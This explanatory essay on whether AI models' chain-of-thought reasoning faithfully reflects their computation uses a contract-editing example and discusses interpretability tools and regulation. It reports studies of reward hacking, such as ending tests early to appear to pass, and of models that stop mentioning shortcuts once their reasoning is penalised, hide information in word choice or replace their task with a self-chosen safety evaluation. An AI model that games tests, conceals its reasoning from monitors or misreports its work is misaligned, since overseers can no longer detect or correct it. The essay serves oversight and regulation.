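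*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asks a model, without planting anything in the prompt, whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The likely cause was a bias towards yes or no that the arguments didn't mention. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% among commercial models but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

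Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the model that disclosed hints only a quarter of the time. The results are compatible because Anthropic's figure covers only cases where a hint changed the answer, while the contradictions come from ordinary questions. A model can be consistent almost all the time and still fail to disclose an outside influence when there is one. The risk for a lawyer therefore depends heavily on what else is in the tool's input.

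Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful and argue that no single test detects them all:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it | Plant a hint and look for an acknowledgement |
| The model needs the extra steps to compute its answer, but the words don't reflect the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers |
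| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model does worse |

In the contract example, a tester might delete the sentence "clause 4 already uses 'paid'" from the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still makes the same edit, it probably didn't need that sentence, although it may have reread clause 4 and reached the same conclusion.

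*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a more general test that needs no planted hint. A complete chain of thought contains everything in the prompt that matters for the answer, so a model that has the reasoning should gain little from also seeing the prompt. The researchers hide either the prompt or the reasoning from the model while it produces its answer, then compare the results. If the model reaches "paid" only when it can see the prompt, it must have used something that it didn't write down. The test requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial products rarely have.

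### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can also make a chain of thought less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means *reward hacking*, or earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that only works on the test cases. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

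Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, and the 61% fall was in words associated with shortcuts. If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start:

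| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | about 89 | about 80 |
| Not mentioned | about 11 | about 46 |

On these figures, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number it took without mentioning them quadrupled. Someone monitoring the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement while the model was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

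OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), the English version of the Japanese explainer, a monitor given only a model's actions detected 60% of cases in which the model ended tests early so that it would appear to pass, while a monitor also given the reasoning detected 95%. When OpenAI penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned the cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* adds that an older model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one.

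A penalty may make a model's written reasoning misleading even if it doesn't target what the model admits. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat but described an honest attempt in its chain of thought, perhaps because the original model wrote that way.

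Companies that sell editing tools could create the same problem. Suppose lawyers tend to reject edits with the comment "this lowers the liability cap" and accept those with the comment "simplified wording". If a company trains its model on which edits lawyers accept, the model may learn to write "simplified wording" more often while continuing to lower caps, even though nobody told it to hide anything.

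Newer models may also reveal less in their written reasoning. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought, and it has more control over what it writes in one. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. A model that can deliberately shape its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but readers can be less sure that the text is a by-product of doing the task.

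### Explanations that change when the work does not

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found that whether an explanation changes is a poor guide to whether the model's behavior has changed. They took 50 programming problems and gradually altered the wording of each, deleting words in some versions, swapping "max" with "min" in others, and replacing an ordinary word with jargon in the rest. They had six models write programs for the altered problems, then ran the programs against the tests for the original ones. A program that passed after a change of meaning therefore did not reflect that change.

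One problem was to count the segments in a line of text, where a segment is a run of characters without spaces. The researchers changed "characters" to "phonemes" (units of sound) and later to "morphemes" (units of meaning). The models still split the text at the spaces. One carefully restated the task in terms of morphemes and then wrote the same program as before.

The researchers also used embeddings to measure how far the explanations had moved from the originals. They considered a distance of 0.30 noticeable to a human reader. More than half of the explanations that moved at least that far came with programs that still passed the original tests.

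Keeping the old program was sometimes sensible, since "non-space morphemes" means very little and a programmer might guess that the writer meant characters. But the swap between "max" and "min" is unambiguous, and the models adapted to it only 54% of the time. These models date from 2025 and had probably seen the problems before, so today's models may do better. The study still shows that new wording in an explanation isn't evidence of new behaviour. If a lawyer asks a model to reconsider the edit to "Fees" and it replies with a thoughtful new paragraph about liability, she should check whether the definition has changed.

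An explanation can also look responsible because the model has changed the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three older models. Claude Sonnet often replaced the task with a safety evaluation of its own. Its reasoning would look sound to an auditor who had the chain of thought but not the original instruction, so the auditor could miss the change. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, with 81.3% of its reasoning in the most faithful category.

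### Tracing one result through the model

Evidence from inside the model provides process transparency, where the process is the model's computation. It doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. Researchers usually work in three stages, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes in detail.

Researchers first look for *features*, which are patterns in the model's internal states that seem to correspond to concepts. The model's state at each point in its computation is a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Researchers train a separate network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each activation by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. This training doesn't require the patterns to mean anything to a person, so someone has to look at the texts in which a pattern is most active and name it.

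The name a researcher gives a pattern can be wrong. If a pattern is active in clauses about "Fees", "Services" and "Liability Cap", a researcher might call it "commercial risk" when it responds only to capitalised terms. Researchers usually check whether the name predicts where the pattern will be active, but a name for something closely correlated with the true trigger can pass that check and then fail on different documents.

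Next, researchers draw an *attribution graph*, a map of which features contributed to which others as the model produced its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers had built the graph with a substitute model, which imitates the original but has parts that are easier to inspect, so the path through Texas was still only a hypothesis about the original.

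Finally, they suppressed the Texas feature and put a California one in its place, and the original model answered "Sacramento". If the feature hadn't represented the state, there would be no reason to expect that answer. Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of intervention as the best available standard because the test doesn't depend on the explanation being right. They add that the features still belong to the substitute, which may not match the original in every respect.

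A similar test on the contract could check whether the model chose "paid" because it was shorter. Researchers would look for a feature related to brevity, suppress it, and see whether the model kept "payable". If it did, they would have good evidence that brevity contributed to the edit. If "paid" still appeared, brevity might be irrelevant, or another pathway might produce the edit on its own.

Tracing a model's internal computation can expose false accounts that a hint test would miss. Anthropic's model said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used two parallel calculations. The prompt contained no planted hint for the model to conceal, and researchers discovered the discrepancy only by examining its internal computation.

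It is hard to say what percentage of a model's behaviour researchers can trace today. Jacob Hilton estimates that they understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, which suggests the scale of the gap, though it doesn't measure how much behaviour they can trace. Tracing also takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, as Šekrst and Geld point out, while people use these models billions of times a day. An investigator could reasonably trace one disputed edit, but nobody could trace every edit in every contract.

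### Turning internal states into text

A method from 2026 makes internal evidence much easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model. One receives an activation and writes a short description of it in English. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original, and score them with:

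score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

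Interventions gave weaker support. When the model was writing a rhyme, the description at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's state. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The description therefore captured something that influenced the result, but it was not a complete account of the plan.

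Other studies have found more uses:

- *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text.
- *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a model before and after extra training. For most of the models that researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, the method recovered the word. It did worse than the best existing methods at detecting one kind of harmful training.

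If a hiring model's internal states reveal an applicant's native language, a regulator should want to know, even if the model never mentions it. But a model can represent a fact without using it, so the regulator would still need an intervention on those states, or a test with altered applications, to find out whether native language affected the score. After a software update, comparing the old and new models could help because it shows what changed in the model, much as a redline shows what changed in a text.

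The descriptions also contain errors, usually in the details rather than the theme. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text, and they check their conclusions by other means.

Šekrst and Geld's deeper objection is that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. A label reading "the contract Anna dropped in the lift" would help a colleague find the right file but tell him nothing about the contract's terms. Similarly, a description could be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about its role. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also raises the possibility that a description reflects processing in the copy that wrote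 it, not in the model being examined. By the paper's definitions, reading internal states can beat reading the transcript only for information missing from the transcript, such as a secret from the model's training.

The method can still be useful despite these objections, since the faulty training data was really there, but a description is closer to a lead to investigate than a finding. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), encourages a stronger reading with its subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who accepts that phrase will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

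### What a regulator could do with each kind of evidence

| Evidence | What a regulator could do with it now | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on an edit | Check it against the document, and against comments on similar edits | Whether it names the real cause |
| Chain of thought | Look for admissions and for influences that the comment leaves out | Whether the model left out anything important |
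| Results of hint tests | Decide how much trust to place in a model's explanations generally | Whether one particular explanation is faithful |
| Traced path with an intervention | Test a specific suspicion about one result | Whether other pathways also contributed |
| Description of internal states | Find leads to follow up | Whether the description is true |

A regulator would need the company's cooperation for most of this. Outside researchers can't reproduce a developer's tests of a chain of thought without the original text. Developers have reason to withhold that text because rivals could train models on it and because it may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But in a pilot by METR, an independent evaluator, developers shared raw chains of thought on agreed terms.

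Developers currently choose what to disclose about their models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five measures and found that none fully reported all five. All three fully reported how much a monitor benefits from reading the model's reasoning, but none published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The companies also use different methods, so a regulator couldn't rank them by their published figures.

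The main legal duties to explain a decision are in Regulation B, the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act. None of these duties expressly requires evidence from inside a model. The US bank regulators' 2026 guidance mentions interpretability measures as one option. The EU's draft annex on AI in drug manufacturing would require feature attribution during testing where applicable, but a company can often produce feature attributions by varying the model's inputs. A European data protection authority could demand evidence from inside a model under its general powers.

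Requiring such evidence for every decision would be premature, because producing it takes a lot of work and the meaning of the results is uncertain. A requirement to keep the prompt, the chain of thought and the exact version of the model would take much less work, and would let an investigator run a hint test or trace a path later if someone disputed the result. It would also preserve what the model wrote at the time, which is better evidence than a reason it writes a month later. For much the same reason, *Chenery* bars an agency from defending a decision with reasons it gave only afterwards.

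### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

Carrying the 1 shows that Claude's answer to 36 plus 59 is right, even though Claude added the numbers another way. Six and nine make 15, so the last digit is 5 and the 1 carries over. Three, five and one make nine, so the total is 95. Anyone can check the answer by following these steps.

Some reasons for edits work in the same way. Suppose the model comments, "Changed to 'paid' because clause 4 limits liability to fees received." The lawyer can read clause 4. If it contains that limit and both sides agreed to it, the edit removes a contradiction and she can accept it. The edit is justified even if the model chose the word out of habit. This is Górski's distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and the case for accepting it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* similarly finds that written reasoning can be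 useful for assessing a model's output even though it isn't a complete account of the process behind it.

The defence depends on the reason being one that the lawyer can check and that supports the edit's legal effect:

| Comment | Can the lawyer check it against the text? | Would it justify the lower cap if true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Clause 4 limits liability to fees received" | Yes | Yes, if both sides agreed to clause 4 |
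| "Simplified wording" | Yes, since "paid" is shorter | No |
| "Standard in the industry" | No, she would need other contracts | Perhaps |
| "Improves clarity" | Hardly | No |

A checkable reason can also leave out the real cause of an edit. If the model lowered the cap because it had read the supplier's email, the customer's lawyer would want to know, even if clause 4 supplied a respectable justification. The email might have influenced a dozen other edits, each with its own respectable comment, and knowing about it can help her find them in a way that a justification for one edit can't. Models' accounts of themselves can be of some use here. Davies and Bearman cite a 2026 study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who found that such explanations help to predict how a model will behave.

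For decisions about people, a sound justification may not satisfy the law. A US lender, for example, has to name the factors it actually used. No equivalent rule applies to edits to a private contract, so a lawyer can accept an edit for her own reasons.

Software companies could make comments more useful without solving the problem of faithfulness by requiring each comment to cite the clause it relies on and list every clause that uses the edited term. For the change to "Fees", the list would include clause 9. Ordinary search software could confirm that the list was complete, and the lawyer would then know which clauses to check, whatever had led the model to choose "paid".
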